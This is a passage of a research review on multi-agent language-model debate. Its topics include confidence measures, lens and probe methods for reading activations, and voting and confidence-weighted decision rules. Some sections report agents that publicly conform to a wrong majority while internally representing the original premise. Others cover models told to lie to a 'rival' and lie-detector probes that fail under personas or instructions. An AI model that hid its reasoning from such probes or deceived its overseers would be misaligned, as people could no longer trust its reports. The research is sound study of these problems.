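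A measure with an AUROC of 0.8 isn't necessarily right about 80% of arguments. It might catch 70% of failures while also flagging 25% of sound arguments. If 5 arguments in 100 are failures, it would flag 3.5 failures and almost 24 sound arguments, so only about one warning in eight would be correct.

The reported scores are probably also too high. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, give separate results for two sets of essays. The Constructor, called the Advocate there, scored 0.849 on one set and 0.759 on the other, a mean of 0.804. Both set scores are the best from a search over many measures. The best measure was the highest log-probability among the first three tokens on one set and the median log-probability of the first five on the other. Choosing a measure after seeing the results favours whichever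 happened to fit those essays, so researchers would need to fix the measure in advance and test it on new essays.

Keramati and colleagues attribute the gap between the roles to the different kinds of mistake each role makes. The Constructor's critical failures often involve invented evidence, which introduces improbable tokens. The Auditor more often breaks a rule, for example by discussing the placeholders that replace names in the essays, which it can do in ordinary words. But this explanation fits poorly with the best measures, which use the first three to five tokens, because these come too early to contain much invented evidence. Arguments that later fail may open differently for some other reason, such as the quality of the essay.

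The researchers also plan to study mathematics and factual questions, but so far they report only on essay scoring, with one model writing the arguments. We therefore don't know whether the difference between the roles would hold when the correct answer is known.

### How much of this is fluent wording

A token's probability depends heavily on how naturally it continues the words before it. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested how much the logic of an argument also affects it. The researchers had three small models write ten solutions to each problem and used measures based on token probabilities to choose one. Then they shuffled the steps of each solution, recalculated the measures and chose again. If the measures reflected the logic, shuffling should have led to worse choices.

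The accuracy of the choices changed little. Averaged across five sets of problems, it fell from 51.8% to 50.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 32.0% to 30.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, and rose from 32.4% to 34.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. Kim and Kim conclude that the measures mostly capture local fluency and familiar patterns. Some of this stability is uninformative. On one set of maths problems, Qwen's choices were right 95.6% of the time with or without scrambling, probably because nearly all of its solutions were correct. Even so, a measure that works about as well on scrambled reasoning as on the original can't depend much on whether one step follows from another.

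An agent could therefore write highly probable text in defence of an answer it would reject if asked directly. Every assigned side has stock phrases, and a familiar argument for a bad policy may be easier to predict than an original argument against it. Kim and Kim studied single models solving problems, so it is unknown how much of Keramati and colleagues' result comes from fluency. Paraphrasing the debaters' arguments and recalculating the probabilities would give an estimate.

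### Positions inferred from movement

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, infer an agent's internal position from how its answers change. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases. Each listed its five most likely diseases with a probability for each. In five further rounds, each agent updated its list after reading its own previous answer and one neighbour's. These probabilities are elicited confidences that a neighbour can read, not token probabilities or private answers.

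With one neighbour, the proposed equation is

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α[x_j(k) − x_i(k)] + β_i[b_i − x_i(k)]

Here x_i(k) denotes agent i's probabilities in round k and x_j(k) its neighbour's. The first bracket moves agent i towards its neighbour with strength α. The second moves it with strength β_i towards b_i, a fixed "anchor" that never appears in the discussion. If both agents give a disease a probability of 0.60, the first bracket is zero. If agent i's anchor is 0.90 and β_i is 0.3, the agent then moves to 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.69.

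Two older models of opinion change are special cases. In the DeGroot model, β_i is zero, so agents only move towards one another. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the anchor is the agent's own opening opinion. In both, an agent's probability for a disease always stays within the range of the group's opening values. But in one discussion among copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's opening value. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the opening range in 77% of Llama's runs, 23% of Qwen3-32B's and 27% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

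A model with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit the data better, so Pokharel and Dantu tested predictions on new data. They ran each of ten cases three times, estimated the parameters from two runs and predicted the round-to-round changes in the third. The score is

R² = 1 − sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared deviations from the average change

A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative score is worse than predicting the average change every time.

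| Agents | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor clearly improved predictions only for Llama. GPT-OSS-20B's mean score of −0.94 is almost entirely due to one case that scored −9.43. Without that case, the mean would be about zero, still below the simpler models. Llama's result also depends on the test. For the COVID case, the anchor model scores 0.81 in the main comparison but averages −0.12 in a separate test that simulates each discussion from its opening opinions.

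Pokharel and Dantu call the anchor the agent's "own internal belief" but acknowledge that this is an interpretation, since they inferred the anchor from the answers rather than measuring it inside the model. The agents' first answers give a simpler reason to doubt that interpretation. An agent's own belief should show most clearly in its first answer, which it gives before reading any others, but Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 outside the range of those first answers. The anchors may describe where a discussion ends up better than they describe what any agent would have answered before it.

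A rise above the opening range also doesn't require a hidden belief. Suppose two agents start with no preference between two diseases, and each reaches 60% for the first after examining different evidence. If their evidence is independent, combining their odds of 1.5 to 1 gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%, which is higher than either agent's 60%. The agents in this experiment are copies of one model reading the same symptoms, so they have little independent evidence to combine. But they may still treat a neighbour's agreement as confirmation, which would produce the same rise without an anchor.

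Researchers could test this by replacing the neighbour's reply with filler, as Qian did. If an agent's probability still rose from 0.60 to 0.93 over five rounds, something other than the neighbour's agreement would be causing the increase. The cause could be an anchor or the agent rereading its own answer, and hiding that answer as well would help distinguish the two.

### Models that withhold their probabilities

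Qian's probability readings cover only the two open-weight models, so we don't know whether the GPT-5.6 members were equally certain of their options. Providers of closed models often withhold token probabilities, and those that share them may return only the most probable few. Researchers can still record which options and agreement labels a closed model chooses, but they will miss any shift in probability that doesn't change the answer or label.

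Repeated sampling can partly substitute for token probabilities, but it takes many samples to detect changes in probabilities close to 100%. With 100 samples before an argument and 100 after it, a fall from 99% to 97% is about the size of the standard error of the difference, so it can't be distinguished from chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,000 samples before and 1,000 after, for every question and every turn.

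## Evidence from internal activations

Token probabilities come from a model's last layer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also look in earlier layers for traces of an answer that the agent doesn't give.

### How a lens turns activations into words

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In the first layer they encode little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the model multiplies them by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

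A lens applies this last step to an earlier layer. If h stands for the activations at that layer, the logit lens calculates

scores = W × normalised(h)

and sorts the vocabulary by score, which gives a ranked list of words. This works only if the earlier layer encodes words in the same way as the last one. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model but fails further back, and according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) the logit lens doesn't work at all on some models.

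The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds a correction:

scores = W × normalised(J × h)

The table J records how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, on average over a thousand texts, for the same token and later ones. The top words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. No correction is needed at the last layer, so the two lenses give the same results there.

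One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

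A word can also rank high without affecting the output. When a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit into a single token, and its word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

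### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou used both lenses on agents that give in to a group. They first tried to read the agent's preferred answer, a multiple-choice letter. To test this method, they had a coordinator tell the agent to report a letter that they knew differed from its own choice. At a layer fixed in advance, the agent's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. Because the method missed this known difference, it couldn't show that an agent had changed its mind, so they looked for a premise of the answer instead.

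Each question links two facts through an intermediate entity that the question doesn't name. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model needs to identify Spain to reach Madrid. The agent first answers alone, and the researchers keep only the questions it gets right. Scripted peers then unanimously say Rome, and a moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. The researchers record the activations just before the agent's second answer. If the agent writes "Rome" while "Spain" still ranks high in earlier layers, it has given in publicly but still represents the premise of its first answer.

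"Spain" might rank fairly high after any question about countries, so Ni and Zou subtract the result for a control entity from an unrelated question:

reading = share of layers with the original entity in the top 100 − share of layers with the control in the top 100

For Qwen3.5-4B they used eight layers, so if "Spain" were in the top 100 in seven of them and the control in none, the reading would be 0.875. They chose the layers and registered their hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. The table gives the results with three peers, averaged over the agents that gave in.

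| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Jacobian lens, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

The Sagrada Familia question is easy to follow but not typical. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, so their results come from other types of question, such as those about the country of a person's birth city. The highest reading, 0.85, comes from only 54 agents.

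The readings also depend on the rank cutoff and the choice of layers. The top 100 is a long list, even though it is a tiny part of a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens or more. With a cutoff of 10, the reading falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. Qwen3.6-27B's reading is 0.22 in the registered layers and 0.73 in a layer near the output, where the logit lens also detects the entity. The sign of the effect is more reliable than its size, because when Ni and Zou dropped the cutoff and compared ranks directly, the original entity still ranked above the control in all four models, by a factor of about 3 to 25.

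The trace is weaker when agents give in. In Qwen3.5-4B, the reading for agents that gave in was 89% of its level on the same questions with agreeing peers. The figure was 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

### Hiding the earlier answer

In the main experiment, the agent's first answer stays in the transcript. A model could easily infer "Spain" from rereading "Madrid", and the lens would then be detecting the effect of the agent's own words. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with that answer replaced by "(answer submitted)". The original entity was still above the control in all four models, including Llama, where it had almost vanished before.

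In another version, the agent heard its peers before it had given any answer. The readings were 0.50 and 0.28 for the two Qwen models, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.39 for Llama. The models can evidently work out the entity from the question alone.

This rules out the echo explanation but also weakens the case for a suppressed opinion. An agent that has not yet answered has no earlier position to hold on to, yet its reading is much the same as that of an agent that has answered. The lens may simply be detecting a step in understanding the question, which any agent would take whatever it went on to say.

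Hiding an agent's first answer from it also changed how often it gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its answer was hidden and 8% when it was visible, apparently because seeing the answer had anchored it. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Designers can therefore change how much a system's agents agree by choosing whether the agents see their own earlier replies.

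### From a premise to a disagreement

An agent can keep the premise and still accept the wrong conclusion. For example, an agent that has been misled about Spain's capital can hold "Spain" in its activations and believe the answer is "Rome". The activations also contained the middle entity behind the peers' wrong answer. Among agents that gave in, its reading under the Jacobian lens was 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. Among agents that kept their answer after a peer had merely mentioned the wrong one, it was at most 0.03. If a trace of the original entity counts as private dissent, a trace of the peers' entity should count as private acceptance, and the averages show both.

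Ni and Zou tested whether the original entity could still affect the answer by adding its direction to the activations of agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a control entity. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their error margins touch. Gemma returned to its original answer in at most 4% of cases and Llama in none. The technique worked in every model, since adding the direction of the answer (Madrid rather than Spain) restored it in 66% to 98% of cases. But adding more of an entity shows only that a model can use it, not that the amount already present was making the stated answer less likely.

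A weak reading is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered all agents to state the wrong answer, they almost always complied. Although nobody had tried to persuade them, the reading fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. An agent that is told what to say may not work out its own answer, so a weak reading isn't evidence that it changed its mind.

Ni and Zou say that "dissent" in their title means a represented premise, not a belief. Their claim that the Qwen agents look like cases of compliance without private acceptance is less careful, because supporting it requires the agents' private answers. Researchers could get these by copying the transcript, as Huang and colleagues did, and asking each agent for its own view. If agents with a strong trace of "Spain" privately returned to "Madrid" more often than agents with a weak one, the lens reading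 would be a useful sign of compliance.

The lens has so far been a poor substitute for asking agents for their answers. In free debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou used the lens to pick each agent's answer from the candidates and counted those picks as votes. In the first round after the opening answers, voting on the stated answers was more accurate in all four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was correct 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the lens picks.

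### Truth probes and personas

Other researchers look for a general signal of truth instead of a particular word. A truth probe is a formula that turns activations into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight. Researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that the formula separates known true statements from known false ones. If the formula still separated them during role-play, it could show when an agent was arguing for something the model otherwise treats as false.

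Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. They used a probe to score false claims that the character would have accepted, for example that a luminiferous aether transmits light, on a scale where a model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of such claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. When the researchers challenged false claims that the model had asserted, it defended them 14.2% of the time. For comparison, they trained a model in a way that makes it broadly malicious. This raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, so the probe can register a larger change. That model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set.

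The scores for these claims rose by 0.05 to 0.43, so they were about 0.38 before any training, well above the average for falsehoods. The probe therefore probably responds in part to how plausible a claim sounds, a possibility that Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives earlier probes a harder test. It uses 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. AUROC measures how well each probe ranks the true answers above the false ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means that the probe tends to rank false answers higher. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

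| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first column makes the probes look better than they are because every false answer came with a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt, two of these probes fell below chance. The last column comes from a separate test of whether probes detect obedience instead of truth. A model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets might write "(13)", which is true but breaks the format, or "[11]", which is false but follows it.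 The older probes in the table scored the false but obedient answer higher. Agents arguing an assigned side are also following instructions, so such a probe could easily score their advocacy as true.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly, with each answer labelled by its factual correctness. Its perfect score on the obedience test was therefore expected, and its 0.976 under personas is more impressive. The probe may still have flaws that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 under the persona prompt.

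### Probes after instructions and arguments

Activations can still encode the truth when a probe reads it backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases can't tell them apart. If it follows the required answer, it will be wrong about the true value in every rival case. Such a probe scored 0.006 on rival cases, while one trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may only have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore claims that the true value can be recovered, not that the model believes or uses it.

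The same ambiguity affects the results in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). Long, Fu and colleagues told two models to judge statements incorrectly and found that probes could still predict the "True" or "False" the models had been told to give. They conclude that the factual signal survives. But when a model reliably reverses the truth, a probe could predict its output by detecting either the fact or the planned reply.

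Longer conversations can change the readings even for probes designed to avoid this problem. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using both ordinary questions and questions asked on an "opposite day", when the model had to give wrong answers. They measured

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

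and replayed conversations in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious or divine. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative, so the probe now scored the false answers as more factual. For general science questions it hardly moved. The conversations had this effect even though another model had written them.

This seems to contradict Sturgeon and colleagues, who found little change under role-play. However, they scored isolated statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "yes" or "no" after several turns in which it had apparently already taken a position. A debate is more like the second case. In one of the replayed scripts, two models argued for and against their own consciousness, and after a few turns the factuality reading began to swing back and forth. Researchers who want to use a probe on debaters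 would therefore have to check it on the disputed question itself, after the speeches, because by then a probe that still works on general facts may have reversed on that question.

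## What decisions built on stated positions can show

A system that decides by vote uses each agent's statement as evidence of what that agent would answer in private, and uses those private answers as evidence of the truth. Either inference can fail while the other holds.

### What a statement tells an observer

The first inference depends on how often an agent would make the same statement if its private answer were different. A likelihood ratio measures this:

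likelihood ratio = P(statement, if the private answer is X) / P(statement, if it is not X)

odds of X after the statement = odds of X before × likelihood ratio

An agent that argues its assigned side regardless of its private answer makes the statement with probability 1, whether or not that answer agrees with the statement. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a passionate speech is no evidence of the agent's private answer. Its arguments may still be useful, because a listener can check a calculation, a quotation or a proof without trusting the agent.

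Stated positions reveal more about private answers when agents have no assigned side. In Huang and colleagues' chats with three adversarial agents, the ordinary agents endorsed the false claim in 34.3% of turns in which their private answer was false and in 2.3% of turns in which it was true. An endorsement was therefore about 15 times as likely when the private answer was false. Private answers were false in 51.6% of turns, so an endorsement raises the probability that the private answer is false from 52% to 94%.

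The absence of an endorsement is much weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 65.7 / 97.7, or 0.67, which lowers the probability of a false private answer only from 52% to 42%. An observer who looks for endorsements will rarely suspect an agent wrongly but will miss about two thirds of the turns in which the private answer is false.

Messages that don't endorse the claim are also a mixture. An outright rejection has a ratio of 7.4 / 61.9, or 0.12, and lowers the probability that the agent had adopted the falsehood to 11%. A message that hedges or ignores the claim has a ratio of 58.3 / 35.8, or 1.6, and raises the probability to 63%, so in these chats such messages were mild evidence of adoption.

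These ratios don't carry over to other settings. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' counts imply that, when the weaker partner had a reason to agree, it agreed publicly in 75% of the turns in which it agreed confidentially and 43% of those in which it disagreed confidentially, a ratio of only 1.7. It also agreed confidentially in just over a quarter of the turns in which it agreed publicly.

Even a ratio of 15 is no evidence for or against the second inference. Agents that endorsed the falsehood in Huang and colleagues' chats usually gave the same wrong answer privately. Ten such endorsements would not be ten independent pieces of evidence, because the agents were copies of one model that had read the same messages.

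### A committee of five

In an invented example, five agents choose between plans A and B, and B is better. Agents 3 and 4 would choose B in private but vote with the apparent majority.

| Agent | Public vote | Stated confidence in it | Private answer | Private confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | A | 80% |
| 2 | A | 70% | A | 70% |
| 3 | A | 70% | B | 60% |
| 4 | A | 70% | B | 60% |
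| 5 | B | 90% | B | 90% |

Under majority vote, A wins 4–1 in public, but B would win 3–2 in private. If the system instead adds up the confidences behind each plan, A wins by 2.9 to 0.9 in public, while B would win by 2.1 to 1.5 in private. Weighting by confidence does not change the public winner because agents 3 and 4 attach their confidence to the answer they state. No other set of confidences consistent with the public votes could change it either. An agent that backs one of two plans should report at least 50% confidence in it, so A's four votes would total at least 2.0 and B's one vote at most 1.0.

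Another rule takes the answer of the agent that reports the highest confidence. Here that is agent 5, so the rule picks B. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that calling agent 1 an expert in its prompt might raise its stated confidence. If that figure rose to 95%, the rule would pick A, although no agent had learned anything.

A third rule multiplies the odds, as if each agent had separate evidence. Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, 70% is 7 to 3 and 90% is 9 to 1, so the public figures give

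odds for A = 4 × (7/3)³ / 9 = 5.6

or 85% for A. The private figures give odds of 2.2 to 1, or 68%, for B.

The private vote is weak evidence too. If the five agents answered independently and each was right 60% of the time, a 3–2 split would favour the majority's plan by only 1.5 to 1. A sincere 4–1 vote would favour it by 3.4 to 1. An observer who treats the public vote as sincere therefore picks the wrong plan and overestimates the evidence for it.

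### Systems that use stated confidence

Lin and Hooi's system, ConfMAD, shows agents each other's confidence during the debate and then takes the most confident agent's answer. They paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Before the debates, they corrected the raw confidences using separate questions with known answers. One correction, Platt scaling, chooses the numbers A and B in

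corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × raw confidence + B))

so that the result matches how often the model is right as closely as possible.

In a debate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o mini and Llama scored 83.3% with confidence figures from corrected token probabilities. The same debate without confidence, decided by vote, scored 78.3%. Voting is a weak baseline with only two agents, because every disagreement is a tie and the program breaks ties at random. Most of the improvement, however, came during the discussion, presumably because the figures helped agents decide whose answer to adopt. Picking one of the two agents' final answers at random would score the average of their accuracies, which was 82.4% with confidence and 78.3% without. Taking the more confident agent's answer added only about one point.

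Poorly calibrated confidence can cancel this benefit. With Phi-4 as the partner and uncorrected token probabilities, debate scored 80.1% on MMLU, slightly below the 80.5% it scored without confidence. After the first exchange of arguments, there were 99 cases where one agent was right, the other was wrong and their confidences differed. The correct agent was more confident in only 27 of them. When the probabilities were corrected with Platt scaling, the correct agent was more confident in 100 of 174 such cases, and accuracy rose to 83.5%. Debate itself can also lower accuracy. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Phi-4 scored 76.0% alone, which was higher than the score of any debate it took part in.

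Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, re-ran ConfMAD with pairs of smaller open models. ConfMAD's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 3 to 8 points lower than that of the better agent working alone on four of five tasks, and about 4 points higher on the fifth, MMLU. Debate without confidence scored within a point of ConfMAD on every task, so the confidence figures added almost nothing in these tests.

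Elahi and colleagues' own method lets an agent's revised answer replace its first one only if its confidence has risen by more than a set threshold. It then combines the two agents' confidences. If they agree, the basic formula is

combined confidence = c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

which is the odds multiplication from the committee example. Confidences of 80% and 70% combine to 90%. This is too high if the agents share evidence, and agents that have just read each other's reasoning certainly do. Elahi and colleagues therefore raise the combined odds to a power w, which they fit on separate questions. The best w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value the 90% becomes 81%.

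The discount cut the average calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for confidence reports, but it cannot change which answer the system chooses. In the committee example, it would lower the confidence in A from 85% to about 75%, and the system would still choose A. The method mainly helps a system decide which answers to withhold. Its F1 score ranged from 0.9 points below to 3.4 points above that of the better single agent.

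### Training agents to use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, offer a mathematical reason why debate so often fails to beat a vote. Suppose identical agents update by adding one count for each answer they read. If three of five answers are right, the right answer receives three fifths of the new counts, and its expected support never rises. Now let each answer count in proportion to its confidence. If right answers carry 8 out of 10 on average and wrong ones 4, the right answer's share is

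(3 × 8) / (3 × 8 + 2 × 4) = 0.75

If the confidences are reversed, its share falls to 0.43, so the argument depends on right answers having higher confidence than wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues did not rely on this being true of ordinary models. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train two small models to report calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' reports. They also made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping five that included as many distinct answers as possible. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), MMLU and graduate-level science (GPQA).

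| Model and test | Vote without debate | Plain debate | Diverse start only | Diverse start, trained without confidence | Diverse start, trained with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
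| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The full method beat the vote in all six rows, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Without training, a diverse start lowered accuracy on MMLU by more than two points for both models. We would expect this on easier questions. If eight of ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, selecting five for variety keeps both wrong answers, and the share of right ones drops from 80% to 60%.

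It is less clear how much of the gain comes from confidence. On GPQA, a diverse start and training in how to combine answers produced 6.0 of Llama's 6.2-point gain without the reward for calibrated confidence. The voting baseline also used the untrained models. Zhu and colleagues could have the trained models vote without debating, to separate the effect of better debate from that of better individual answers.

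Without such training, agents may ignore one another's confidence. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of agents logic puzzles about knights, who tell the truth, knaves, who lie, and spies, who may do either. The estimated effect of showing the agents each other's confidence was 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so it could easily be zero. In one of the teams, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time when facing a wrong majority, while the smaller Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time.

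Discussion nevertheless helped these teams substantially. The majority's answer was correct on 17.3% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 break ties, which may account for some of the rise, but individual agents also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1%. Agents can check each claim in a logic puzzle against the rules, so a sound argument can persuade them for good reason.

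### Changing the decision rule

Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared consensus, voting and judge rules, using Llama 3 agents with different personas. Under the consensus rules, discussion ended when half, two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the voting rules, agents discussed the question for three rounds, wrote final answers and then chose among them. Depending on the rule, they each cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved as many as they liked or distributed up to 25 points. Under the judge rule, a new agent read the final answers and wrote its own.

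Agents did better on tests of knowledge when they decided by consensus, and better on tests of logic when they decided by voting or judging. Results improved when agents first worked out their own solutions, but got worse with longer discussions.

Kaesberg also varied whether agents saw confidence scores or the full discussion when they voted, and whether they voted publicly or anonymously. Overall, these variations made little difference. Anonymity may matter less here than in Bito and colleagues' experiment because no agent was given a preference that conflicted with the group's. The test could also have missed small effects, because Kaesberg chose the number of questions per dataset to allow a margin of error of five percentage points, which is as large as ConfMAD's gain on MMLU.

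### Confidence and action

Weighting by confidence is most useful if agents also act on their confidence, so that an unsure agent yields more readily than a sure one. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, act on their confidence.

In the first test, the models forecast real events and then bet up to $100 on them at odds from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A bet counted as consistent if it was on the side that the model's own forecast favored at those odds. No model was consistent in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models were inconsistent in more than half. Six of the seven models had always chosen the right side when betting on a fair coin, which suggests they understood the task.

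A fair coin has no likelier side, though, so bets on it can't involve the easy mistake of backing the likelier outcome regardless of the price. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 80%, it should bet against the event. A model that simply backs what it expects to happen will bet on the event, even if it fully accepts its own forecast. Some of the inconsistent bets may come from this mistake.

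The second test gave the model a search tool for trivia questions. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and instructed the model to use it only when unsure of an answer. Pal and colleagues found that the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching was mostly positive but moderate. It was close to zero for Mistral Small's stated confidence and for Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities.

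The third test is closest to a debate. A user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept the answer. They measured confidence by token probabilities and, for the open models, also by repeated sampling. Readiness to defend an answer had a moderate positive link with both measures. The link was strongest for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and no stronger for the Gemini models than for much smaller open ones. The researchers did not use stated confidence, so the test cannot show whether readiness to defend an answer is related to the number an agent reports.

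Better-calibrated models were not clearly more consistent. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests. With only seven models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the tests could have missed a real relationship. The three ways of measuring confidence can't be reliably ranked by consistency, because sampling was used only in the challenge test and stated confidence only in the other two. Average consistency was 0.36 for stated confidence, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.61 for sampling.

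The results suggest that stubbornness is not a reliable sign of confidence. One of Kaesberg's three confidence measures was how similar an agent's answers remained from round to round. If a model defends some of its doubtful answers and abandons some of its confident ones, this measure partly reflects how the model reacts to pressure. Prompts can somewhat strengthen the link between stubbornness and confidence. When Pal and colleagues had the open models state a confidence after their first answer, the correlation in the challenge test rose by 0.19 with confidence measured by sampling, but by only 0.01 with token probabilities.

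### Debate before a judge

When two debaters argue assigned sides before a judge, the method relies on an equally able opponent to expose each debater's false claims, so nobody has to assume that either is sincere. Overconfidence also matters less, as long as the judge ignores how sure the debaters sound.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, with three turns of up to 100 words. Each debater also had to keep to a broader true or false view of the technology, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

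Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the judges started with a mistaken general view of the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which would fit 92 judges giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it. In consultancies, which have no opposing debater, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The opponent therefore seems to matter, although the two groups of judges started at different levels of accuracy.

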